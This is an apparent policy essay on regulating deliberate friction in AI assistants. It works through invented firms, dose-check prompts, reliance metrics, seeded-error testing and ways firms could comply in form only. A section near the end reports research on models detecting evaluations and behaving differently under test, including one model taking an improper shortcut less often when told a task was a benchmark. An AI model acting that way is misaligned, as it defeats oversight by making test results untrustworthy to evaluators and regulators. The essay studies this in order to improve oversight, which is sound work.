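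The rule should also expire after perhaps three years unless the regulator renews it. Colorado's draft would let advances in technology reopen the question of whether a safeguard is feasible, which could justify adding safeguards but wouldn't remove ones that are no longer useful. A friction mandate should require an earlier review if independent tests show that the error rate has become too low to justify a prompt.

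### One firm and one question about a dose

Suppose a firm called Alder offers a general-purpose assistant as a phone app, a voice service and an API. The process duty drafted above applies to Alder. A father asks the assistant how much paracetamol syrup (acetaminophen in the United States) he can give his four-year-old.

Alder first uses a small, separate model to check whether the question and the draft answer involve a medicine dose. This model misclassifies some requests, as these invented examples illustrate.

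| Request | Classifier's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much paracetamol syrup can I give my four-year-old? | Prompt | Correct |
| Is one full syringe of the pink stuff OK for her? | No prompt | **Risky question missed** |
| How much quinine did Victorian explorers take for malaria? | Prompt | **Harmless question interrupted** |
| How much syrup goes in a pecan pie? | No prompt | Correct |

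Suppose that 2,000 of every 100,000 requests carry a real risk of a wrong dose. The classifier catches 1,900 of them but also interrupts 980 harmless requests. A more sensitive setting would catch 80 more risky requests but interrupt 3,920 more harmless ones. At the invented values used earlier for a medication question and a trivial one, that change would gain about $90 and cost about $392, so Alder keeps the less sensitive setting. If mistakes with children's medicine did much more harm than the earlier example assumed, Alder should choose the more sensitive setting.

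These figures also show why a regulator should ask for more than one measure. Colorado's draft would require firms to report the share of their crisis referrals that went to conversations involving a real risk of suicide or self-harm. The equivalent figure for Alder's dose prompts is 66%. Alder could push it close to 100% by showing prompts only in the most obvious cases, but it would then miss many more risky questions. The draft would also ask firms to explain how they measure missed cases, but let them choose the metric. Requiring every firm to report the share of risky cases it missed, which is 5% for Alder, would make it harder for firms to improve their results by showing fewer prompts.

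Next, Alder estimates how uncertain the answer is by generating it five times and comparing each version with the medicine's official leaflet. All five agree with the leaflet, so the answer looks reliable, but they all assume the weaker of the two strengths of syrup sold in some countries. The same volume of the stronger syrup would contain about twice as much medicine. Alder therefore checks separately for missing facts that could change the dose, such as the strength of the syrup, the child's weight or another medicine containing the same drug.

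The type of friction depends on which fact is missing. Alder asks the father to look at the bottle, which takes a few seconds and could reveal the mistake. A confidence figure of 95% wouldn't tell him what to check, and a ten-second delay would only make him wait.

Before showing the dose, the assistant displays this line: "The amount depends on the strength. Does your bottle say 120 mg in 5 ml?" If he taps "Yes", he sees the dose. If he taps "No or not sure", he sees the amount for each strength, clearly labelled, with a link to the leaflet and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist.

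The voice service asks him to read out the strength on the bottle. If he doesn't reply, it repeats the question once, then gives the dose and names the strength it applies to. Companies that use the API receive the answer with a label showing that the strength is unknown. In every version, Alder avoids implying that a pharmacist has checked the answer. Colorado's law prohibits operators from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of a licensed health professional.

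An option below the prompt lets users turn it off for their own medicines. That option doesn't affect this question, because the medicine is for a child. Alder also shows the prompt when it is unclear who will take the medicine.

Each time the prompt appears, Alder logs the date, the model version, the classifier's score, the prompt's wording, whether it was on screen or spoken, and what the user chose. It leaves out names and the text of the conversation, and after 90 days it keeps only totals, because even a short record of someone's questions about medicine can reveal an illness.

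Alder can't find the questions its classifier missed in the log, since a missed question produces no prompt. Only about one in 1,000 requests without a prompt is risky, so finding them by reading a random sample would take a long time. Alder instead searches the answers to these requests for words such as "syringe", "tablet" and "spoonful", removes identifying details and has pharmacists read the results. They find the question about the pink stuff, and Alder adds similar examples to the classifier's training data.

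Alder then prepares its file for the regulator:

- the products covered, the model each one uses and who is responsible for it
- the situations that trigger friction, and why Alder chose them
- the numbers of risky requests caught and missed and harmless ones interrupted, with the total number of requests
- the screen and voice wording in every language, with screenshots and recordings
- who can switch the prompt off, and how many people have done so
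- how users responded, including the results of tests that failed
- each change to the model or wording, and the faults Alder found and fixed

Alder should not have to write a different file for every state. Under Colorado's draft, it could submit an annual report written for another jurisdiction if the report is reasonably similar, with an appendix for anything missing. The Department could also ask Alder for the underlying records or a demonstration, and it would have 30 days to comply. Alder therefore needs to keep the test data behind each figure and a working copy of each version of the prompt.

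## Testing whether the friction works

Alder's file can prove that the dose prompt appeared on the father's screen, but not that he looked at the bottle before tapping "Yes". A regulator could ask a firm to show that a feature is present, that people notice and understand it, or that it improves their decisions. Existing rules mostly require only that the feature be present.

| What the firm has to show | Rules that ask for it |
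|---|---|
| The feature is present | California's SB 243, New York's companion law, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act |
| People can find and use it | California's SB 1119, through tests with children and parents by January 2028 |
| People decide better | None, although Colorado's draft treats it as a factor in judging voice notices |

SB 243 requires a "clear and conspicuous" break reminder, according to *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. An operator can comply without knowing whether any child has read the reminder or taken a break. AB 2023 proposed usability tests every year, twice as often as SB 1119 requires.

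Even if people notice a feature, they may not act differently, as Elangovan and colleagues found with their browser extension.

### Counting good and bad decisions

To find out whether people decide better, researchers show them answers already known to be right or wrong and count how many they accept:

Overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers shown

Underreliance rate = right answers rejected / right answers shown

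A firm should report how often people follow right advice separately from how often they override wrong advice, because a combined score can hide a problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, and the difference was not significant. The score apparently rose because people followed more of the right advice, not because they caught more errors.

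These rates also include mistakes that people would have made without the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore asked people for an answer before and after they saw the AI's. Their two measures cover only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer / all wrong first answers where the AI was right

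Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all right first answers where the AI was wrong

Here is an example with invented figures for 200 yes-or-no decisions:

| AI's answer | Person's first answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 36 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 14 |

People ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 64 of 100 cases, so the overreliance rate is 64%. But in 40 of those cases they had already made the same mistake, so the AI misled them in only 24. They avoided the AI's mistake in 36 of the 60 cases where they hadn't already made it, so relative self-reliance is 60%. The underreliance rate is 26%, and relative AI reliance is 35% (14 of 40).

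Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and showed each person eight right and eight wrong suggestions from an AI. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised the rate at which people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one (relative AI reliance) from 29.6% to 38.9%. The rate at which they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance) fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not statistically significant. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a clearer tradeoff. Explanations that included examples led people to accept more right corrections than explanations without examples did, but also to abandon more of their own right answers.

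Researchers don't agree on which measures to use. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the simple rates, ten used the measures from Schemmer and colleagues, and two used another scheme. That scheme calls it "beneficial over-reliance" when someone changes a wrong answer to the AI's right one, which is the opposite of what most readers would expect. A law that mentions overreliance therefore needs to define it.

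The simple rates are better for a compliance test. A before-and-after test makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which is itself a cognitive forcing function, so it would add friction to the group that is supposed to have none. A father asking about a dose also may not have a first answer. A firm can instead include a group without AI to see how often people make mistakes on their own.

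### Why clicks, time and trust are poor substitutes

Firms already record clicks and time on screen, so they may prefer to report those. But friction can increase both without making users think. For example, one of Chen and Gero's designs showed the chatbot's reply only while the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, which takes physical effort but doesn't require thinking about the reply.

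*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared people's actions with the errors they accepted. When planning a trip, people who accepted more errors typically pasted text five or six times a minute. People who accepted fewer pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text. In another task, however, one pattern associated with accepting errors began with a long pause before the person wrote to the chatbot. A firm that used time spent as a measure of thought would have wrongly taken that pause as a sign of care. Only nine people showed this pattern, so it is limited evidence about how users behave, but it suggests that time spent may be a misleading measure.

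Self-reported trust is also easy to collect, but it is an incomplete measure of how much people rely on an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI did follow its advice more often, but their stated reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in what they did. In the hotel experiment, average trust was nearly the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), although one group accepted noticeably more of the AI's right corrections.

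People can also prefer the design that helps them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged the fat content of meals with an AI's help. They noticed the AI's errors more often when it showed similar meals, but preferred and trusted it more when it listed ingredients. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants found the "WhatIf" exercise more helpful than "Assumptions", but those who did "WhatIf" accepted more faulty drafts.

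### A seeded-error test

A seeded-error test measures how many deliberately planted errors people accept. Liu and colleagues ran one with 77 people, who ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers prepared 11 errors for the article and 20 for the trip, such as false admission prices, and told the chatbot to defend them. They counted how many errors remained in each person's finished work.

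This shows that the method works for long tasks as well as single questions. It would need changes to serve as a compliance test. Liu and colleagues didn't compare versions with and without friction, and their score counted errors that people accepted but not useful answers that they rejected. A chatbot instructed to defend its mistakes may also be more misleading than an ordinary one, which might back down when challenged.

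Suppose Alder wants to test its dose prompt. It recruits parents of young children and gives each ten questions about an imaginary child, with photographs of the medicine bottles. They can search the web, as they could at home, and must say how many millilitres they would give. Alder asks for a dose because people behave differently when researchers ask them to assess the AI instead of making the decision themselves. In the experiments by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, people who had to predict the AI's answer preferred the opposite kind of explanation from those who had to judge the meal.

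Alder next prepares a right and a wrong answer to each question, similar in length and tone, and pharmacists check both. The wrong answers come from mistakes its models have made. Some are based on the weaker syrup, an error the prompt should help people catch. Alder also includes answers that fail to account for a second medicine containing the same drug, because testing only the error the prompt was built for would overstate how well it works. Each parent sees nine right answers and one wrong one, on a randomly chosen question.

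A computer then assigns parents at random to use the assistant with or without the prompt. A smaller group gets only the bottles and the web. Alder runs its real classifier in the group with the prompt, so the prompt doesn't appear on questions the classifier misses. Parents might trust those answers more because they have no prompt, and the test should include that drawback.

Alder compares the overreliance and underreliance rates of the two main groups, along with the time people took. It counts everyone who started, including people who gave up. If Alder left out impatient parents who quit when they saw the prompt, their group would look more careful than it was.

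The prompt may work only while it is new. Alder therefore tests half the parents immediately and the other half after four weeks of ordinary use, during which the prompt appears as often as it would in the real product. If the prompt prevents many errors on the first day but few after four weeks, the later result is a better guide to its effect on regular users.

### Whether it is right to show people false answers

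A false dose could hurt someone who remembered it and used it later. Liu and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board and informed consent from participants, which should be the minimum. Alder should also use imaginary patients and correct every false answer before the parent leaves. The correction is another reason to test each parent only once, since a parent who has just learned that an answer was false will be more suspicious next time.

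People who consent to the test know that some answers are wrong, which will probably make them more careful than usual. If both groups receive the same warning, Alder can still compare them fairly. But both may accept fewer errors than ordinary users would, so a legal limit on the overreliance rate would be easier to meet in the test than in real life.

Alder could instead study live users, but it shouldn't plant false doses, because these users are giving real medicine to real children. If the regulator allowed it, Alder could switch the prompt off for a random group and wait for the assistant to make mistakes on its own. At an error rate of 0.5%, each group would need about 202,000 dose answers to include 1,010 wrong ones, and pharmacists would have to find them. Alder still wouldn't know how much medicine parents measured out.

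A recruited panel is therefore better for measuring how often people accept the assistant's errors, and live use is better for measuring how often they dismiss the prompt or turn it off. The panel has to resemble the product's users. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or online crowd workers, and many set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. To test a hospital product, Alder would need to recruit nurses.

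### How many people a test needs

Suppose parents accept 40% of wrong answers without the prompt, and Alder wants to be able to detect a fall to 34%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.34. The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless prompt would produce a significant difference in one test out of 20. The figure 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so a prompt with this effect would produce a significant result in four tests out of five.

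n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2244) / 0.0036 ≈ 1,010

The number rises steeply as the effect gets smaller:

| Accepted errors fall from 40% to | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% | 350 |
| 34% | 1,010 |
| 37% | 4,120 |
| 39% | 37,500 |

The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average. If a study of that size showed each person one wrong answer, half of them with friction and half without, it could reliably detect friction's effect only if the share of people accepting the answer fell by at least about 15 percentage points. Showing each person several wrong answers reduces the number of people needed, but also teaches them to expect errors.

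Alder needs 1,010 parents in each group on the first day and another 1,010 in each group after four weeks, or 4,040 in total, not counting the group without AI. Liu and colleagues paid participants $25 for about an hour and a half. At that rate, paying the 4,040 parents for a half-hour test would cost about $34,000, plus whatever Alder paid parents for using the assistant in between. A large provider could easily afford this, but a start-up with several features to test might not. A regulator could let small firms that use the same prompt share a test.

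### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

A nudge, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, makes a small change to how a choice is presented without removing any options. Much deliberate friction fits that description. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared 126 trials by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States, covering 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

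Shrinking the effect of Alder's prompt by the same proportion, from a fall of six points to about one, would be a crude adjustment. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. When many researchers run small trials and journals prefer striking results, the published trials tend to be the ones that overestimated the effect. A large test that Alder registered in advance and had to report whatever the result should therefore overstate the effect much less than a typical published experiment.

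Regulators should also be careful about whose predictions they use. In the earlier working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that most forecasters overestimated the effects of the government nudges, while people who ran nudges professionally predicted them almost perfectly.

A law that required products to match the effect found in a published experiment would probably set a standard that few could meet. Legislators could instead work out how large an effect must be to justify the interruption. Using the invented values from the earlier medication question, but assuming users accept 40% of wrong answers, a prompt that lowered that share by six points would gain about 12 cents per showing. It would break even at 4.8 points. If the effect shrank to one point in use, the prompt would lose about 38 cents per showing if people still rejected as many right answers because of it, or about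 6 cents if those rejections shrank in proportion.

If the law required a measured drop of at least six points, a product whose true drop was six would fail about half the time by chance. With 1,010 people in each group, a measured drop of six points has a margin of error of about four points either way. A fairer rule would initially require firms to show that the drop is greater than zero and to publish the estimate with its margin of error. A firm that failed could test more people, provided it combined the new results with the old ones. The regulator could require a larger drop once it had comparable results from several products.

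### Conversations without a single answer

These tests work best when the user has one answer to accept or reject. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often ask chatbots follow-up questions, keep one paragraph and rewrite another, or seek advice that has no agreed right answer. They propose measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final version, how its influence builds up over a conversation, and whether the user reached their goal days or weeks later.

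The amount of surviving text is a weak measure by itself, because someone who keeps a correct paragraph has done nothing wrong. Counting surviving errors, as Liu and colleagues did, is more useful. Later outcomes matter more to users, but they depend partly on luck. The woman considering a job in Singapore could decide sensibly and still be unhappy there, so researchers would have to compare large groups randomly assigned to use the assistant with or without friction.

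A trial of break reminders on companion chatbots could follow users for several months and measure their total use, their mood and the time they spend with other people.

### What outside auditors need to see

Outsiders can do some testing without a firm's cooperation. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI as consumer products, not just the underlying models. Friction needs to be tested the same way, because Alder's prompt is part of the app. But an outsider can't make the app display a prepared wrong answer, or find out about a test the firm abandoned.

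*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends independent auditors who can examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the kinds of evidence an auditor might use, including policies, incident records, staff interviews, test outputs, logs and code. To check a friction test, an auditor would need:

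- the plan, the date the firm registered it, and a list of every test the firm started
- the questions, with the right and wrong answers and the name of whoever checked them
- each participant's group and decisions, without names, including people who dropped out
- the versions of the model, classifier and prompt used in the test and in the live product
- records of how often the live prompt appears and how often people turn it off
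- a working copy of the product into which the auditor can insert answers of its own

The working copy is the most valuable item, because it lets the auditor repeat the test with questions that the firm has never seen.

Current audit laws focus on whether a firm follows its procedures. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year to assess their internal controls and compliance with the law, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). California's SB 1119, as published on GovBuddy, similarly defines a child safety audit as a check of "internal controls, processes, and systems". A firm could pass either audit even if its reminders had no effect on users.

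California could still require audit reports to include results from tests of users' behaviour. The California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, an analysis written before the bill passed, says the bill would require the attorney general to set audit procedures and the contents of audit reports by January 2028. AB 2023 proposed giving qualified researchers anonymised totals from the audits. With totals for each group, researchers could recalculate the main result but couldn't check whom the firm had left out.

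Some results should be public. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends that legislators review the effects of chatbot laws after passing them. To review a friction mandate, they would need each firm's overreliance and underreliance rates on a common set of questions, with and without the friction feature.

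## Catching compliance in form only

Alder wants its dose prompt to work. Suppose a rival, Birch, loses customers whenever it interrupts them and only wants to satisfy the inspector. Birch could follow the wording of most friction rules without making its users any more careful, as many websites did with cookie banners. The regulator could detect most of these tactics from Birch's own figures, but only if it asked for the right ones.

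### Hedging every answer

If a rule requires a warning on doubtful answers, Birch can put one on every answer. An inspector would never find a doubtful answer without a warning, and users would soon ignore the warnings. A regulator can detect this by comparing how often the warning appears on right answers and on wrong ones. If the two rates are about the same, the warning doesn't help users tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

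Birch can do the same with numbers. Suppose the rule sets a limit on expected calibration error, and Birch's model is right 90% of the time. If the assistant states 90% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but users can't tell which answers to check. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, warn that calibration error can mislead in this way. A firm can get close to this result without trying to cheat, as GPT-5.6-sol's nearly uniform confidence figures showed.

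The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, does distinguish a constant figure from a useful one. Birch's model has a gap of 0.1 on the 90% of answers that are right and 0.9 on the 10% that are wrong:

Brier score = 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

Suppose another model is also right 90% of the time but separates its answers into two equal groups. It states 98% on one group and 82% on the other, and is right exactly that often in each. Its calibration error is also zero, but its Brier score is lower, which is better:

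Brier score = ½ × (0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98²) + ½ × (0.82 × 0.18² + 0.18 × 0.82²) = 0.0836

That small difference matters a lot to users. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and someone who checked only the 82% group would find 90 of them. Someone who checked half the answers from Birch's model would find about 50.

A limit on the Brier score alone would still be easy to get around, because a model can also improve its score by being more accurate. The table adds two more models to show this.

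| Model | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC | Errors found by checking the least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, always states 90% | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.50 | About 50% |
| Right 90% of the time, states 98% or 82% | 0 | 0.0836 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Right 92% of the time, always states 92% | 0 | 0.0736 | 0.50 | About 50% |
| Right 90% of the time, same two groups, but states 99% or 97% | 0.08 | 0.0949 | 0.72 | 90% |

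The third model has the best Brier score, although its confidence figure is useless. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score combines calibration, resolution (how much accuracy varies between confidence levels) and uncertainty, which depends only on overall accuracy. A regulator can remove the effect of accuracy by comparing each model's score with what it would get if it always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence. The second model beats that benchmark by 0.0064, and the third doesn't beat it.

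The fourth model shows why a rule can't rely on AUC alone either. AUC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so a model that inflates them all equally keeps the same score, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. Users would see 97% on answers that are right only 82% of the time. The rule has to require both calibration and discrimination between safer and riskier answers. Firms should also report accuracy, because a model that was wrong 90% of the time and always showed 10% confidence would score 0.09 too.

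### Weak objections and easy dismissals

Birch could meet a duty to give counter-arguments by giving weak ones. If a user is leaning towards taking the job in Singapore, Birch's assistant could list four good reasons to go and then spend just as many words on how she might miss her favourite café. A check on length wouldn't catch this, but the paired test would if independent reviewers first listed the considerations that matter most. It would reveal, for example, an assistant that mentions the partner's visa to users who want to stay but not to users who want to go, who most need to hear that objection.

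Birch could also design its prompts for quick dismissal, with a large "Continue" button always in the same place. Michael Atleson, a former lawyer at the FTC, says a useful pause should be more than "rubber-stamping or checking a box" (Speculative Friction's *Cautionary Tales and Compliance*). If most people dismiss a 20-word prompt in under a second, they can't have read it. A seeded test gives better evidence. For Alder's dose prompt, a tester can hand people a bottle of the stronger syrup and count how many still tap "Yes". The rule should also require both answers to be equally prominent.

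If the rule lets adults switch friction off, Birch could show "Tired of these messages? Turn them off for good" under every prompt. Its figures might improve, because the people who dismissed prompts fastest would no longer see any. The regulator should ask what share of risky answers appeared without a prompt because the user had switched prompts off, and compare that share across versions of the screen. If it jumped from 5% to 40% after a redesign, Birch would have to explain why. The rule could allow the switch but ban firms from promoting it. An anti-circumvention clause like the one Sibony and colleagues describe would cover tactics that legislators hadn't thought of.

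### Exempt requests and easy tests

Birch has a reason to interpret any exemption broadly. If the rule exempts appointment booking, Birch's software might classify a question about a dose as part of booking a vaccination. The log wouldn't record a missing prompt, because the software had classified the question as exempt.

Inspectors can look for this by asking the same question in many wordings and by reading a random sample of exempt requests. If they read 300 and find no risky ones, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of exempt requests are risky. But on a service with 10 million exempt requests a day, that could leave almost 100,000 risky ones a day. They would also need to search the exempt requests for words such as "tablet", as Alder does with requests that got no prompt.

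Birch could also choose easy questions for its seeded-error test. People who already know the usual dose of a common painkiller will reject a wrong one with or without a prompt. If 95% of the group without AI get the dose right, the questions are too easy for the test to show much about the prompt. Birch could also leave out questions that its model refused to answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because excluding refusals would make the models that refuse hard questions most often look better. A regulator should set the same kind of rule in advance, draw the questions from real risky requests, and keep some of them secret until the test.

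### Products that behave differently under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that met the rules only during tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars had software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported that the software fooled the agency for seven years.

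The EPA and California's regulator uncovered the software after researchers at West Virginia University raised questions about the cars' emissions in use (DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*). The EPA then changed its testing. Bunker (2015) warned manufacturers in a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, that the agency might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably meet in normal use, and reminded them that they had to supply production vehicles on request.

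Regulators call such software a defeat device, and *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the idea to AI. Its definition has three parts: something that distinguishes a test from ordinary use, a hidden change in behaviour, and a better test result. The definition doesn't require intent, so it covers behaviour that a model learns in training as well as deliberate tricks. One example is a chatbot that Meta entered in a public ranking in April 2025. It briefly came second, but Meta released a different version of Llama 4 to the public.

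Many current models can tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). More broadly, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

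A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But the second paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

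Results from November 2026 are more worrying, though preliminary. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. Mentioning the benchmark made little difference to the previous version, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the mention and 53% with it. In Anthropic's audit, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

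None of this research tested friction. The risk is greatest for features the model writes itself, because it might produce a stronger counter-argument when a question looks like part of an exam. The risk is lower for fixed prompts that separate software triggers and for seeded-error tests that use prepared answers.

The EPA's remedy would suit AI as well. Inspectors should use ordinary accounts, ask questions the way real users do, and compare the results with records of live use. If the assistant gives good counter-arguments in 90% of official tests but only 50% of similar live conversations, the firm should have to fix the gap even if no one intended it.

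### Too many warnings, and users who leave

Firms that want to comply can also make a rule fail. If the law punishes missing warnings but not unnecessary ones, a firm's safest course is to warn too often. In every 100,000 requests, Alder's more sensitive setting would catch 80 more risky ones but leave users about $300 worse off overall. Suppose the law fines firms $1,000 for each missing warning, and the regulator finds one in 100 of them. Failing to warn on those 80 requests would cost Alder an average of $800 in fines, while users would bear the cost of the extra interruptions, so Alder would have good reason to choose the setting that is worse for users.

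Proposition 65, a 1986 California law, requires businesses to warn people about exposure to listed toxic chemicals. Private parties can sue over a missing warning, and many businesses post one without measuring whether the exposure is large enough to require it. To avoid the same result, a friction mandate should limit how often firms interrupt harmless requests. It should also not penalise a firm for individual misses if its overall miss rate stays within an agreed limit.

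Friction may also drive users to products without it. Some will run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers, where no provider controls the interface. A firm won't see this in its own figures, because they exclude people who have left.

Whether friction still reduces harm when users switch to another product depends on how safe that product is. Suppose friction cuts harm by 20% for those who stay. If the alternative is as safe as the original was without friction, total harm still falls unless everyone leaves. If the alternative causes twice as much harm per user, total harm rises once more than about 17% of users switch (0.2 ÷ 1.2). The difference between products can be much larger than twofold. On the physics calculations, the open-weight GLM 5.3 made 29 times as many errors as GPT-6 Astra.

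A regulator can limit this by applying the same duty to every company that offers an assistant to the public, including those that build on open-weight models. It can't realistically police private copies, and trying to would mean inspecting people's computers. Regular surveys of which assistants people use, including people who have left regulated products, would show whether the rule was driving many users away.

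### What enforcement needs

New York City's law on AI in hiring shows what can happen when enforcement is weak. It requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias. In December 2025, a state audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The state auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). The city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the comptroller's press release, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). Similarly, an inspector who relied on Birch's own list of risky requests would miss the ones Birch had left out.

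The table sets out what a regulator would need to inspect one large assistant. The staffing figures are rough estimates.

| Tool | What it can catch | Staff | Access | Regulators that have used something similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Missing or buried features, warnings on every answer | Two or three inspectors | Ordinary free and paid accounts on several devices | EU consumer authorities checked 399 online shops and found at least one of three dark patterns on 148 |
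| Log inspection | Misclassified requests, promoted off switches, different versions for testers | A data analyst and an engineer for several weeks | Legal power to demand records and stop the firm deleting them | In January 2025 the European Commission ordered X to preserve documents about its recommendation system and requested technical access |
| Unannounced seeded tests | Friction that appears but doesn't help | A small research team, subject experts and paid participants | A working copy of the live product | The US Food and Drug Administration sends underage buyers into shops to see whether staff will sell them tobacco |
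| Complaints | Faults that users can see | Caseworkers trained to recognise a violation | The firm's complaint records and a public reporting form | New York City, with poor results |
| Penalties | Evasion that would otherwise pay | Lawyers and an economist | Numbers of users affected and records of design decisions | The EPA, with the Justice Department, against Volkswagen |

Test accounts are the easiest place to start because they need no cooperation from the firm. AISI, which is not a regulator, released a test that works in a similar way, RealityTest, in June 2026. It checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask, in five languages and in text and speech (AISI). Inspectors should vary their accounts and payment details so that a firm can't easily recognise them.

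Complaints are a poor way to find subtle evasion. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 80% of participants didn't flag any manipulative messages, although the program let them. People are more likely to report an off switch that doesn't work than a counter-argument that is too weak. A regulator should use complaints to decide what to inspect first, but shouldn't take a lack of them as evidence of compliance.

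Penalties have to exceed what a firm expects to gain by evading the rule. Suppose Birch earns an extra 10 cents a month from each of its 5 million users by weakening its prompts, or $500,000 a month. A flat penalty of $15,000 a day is about $450,000 a month, so evasion would be profitable even if the regulator always caught it. If the regulator caught one evading firm in four, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million a month, or 40 cents per affected user. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion, about $7,300 per car, in criminal penalties and civil settlements with the government, on top of earlier settlements.

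Penalties on this scale should apply only to deliberate evasion, and honest faults should incur the lower daily rate. The firm's own tests can help tell the two apart. If Birch tested two versions of a prompt, found that people caught fewer errors with one, and released that one because it kept more customers, its records would be strong evidence of intent.
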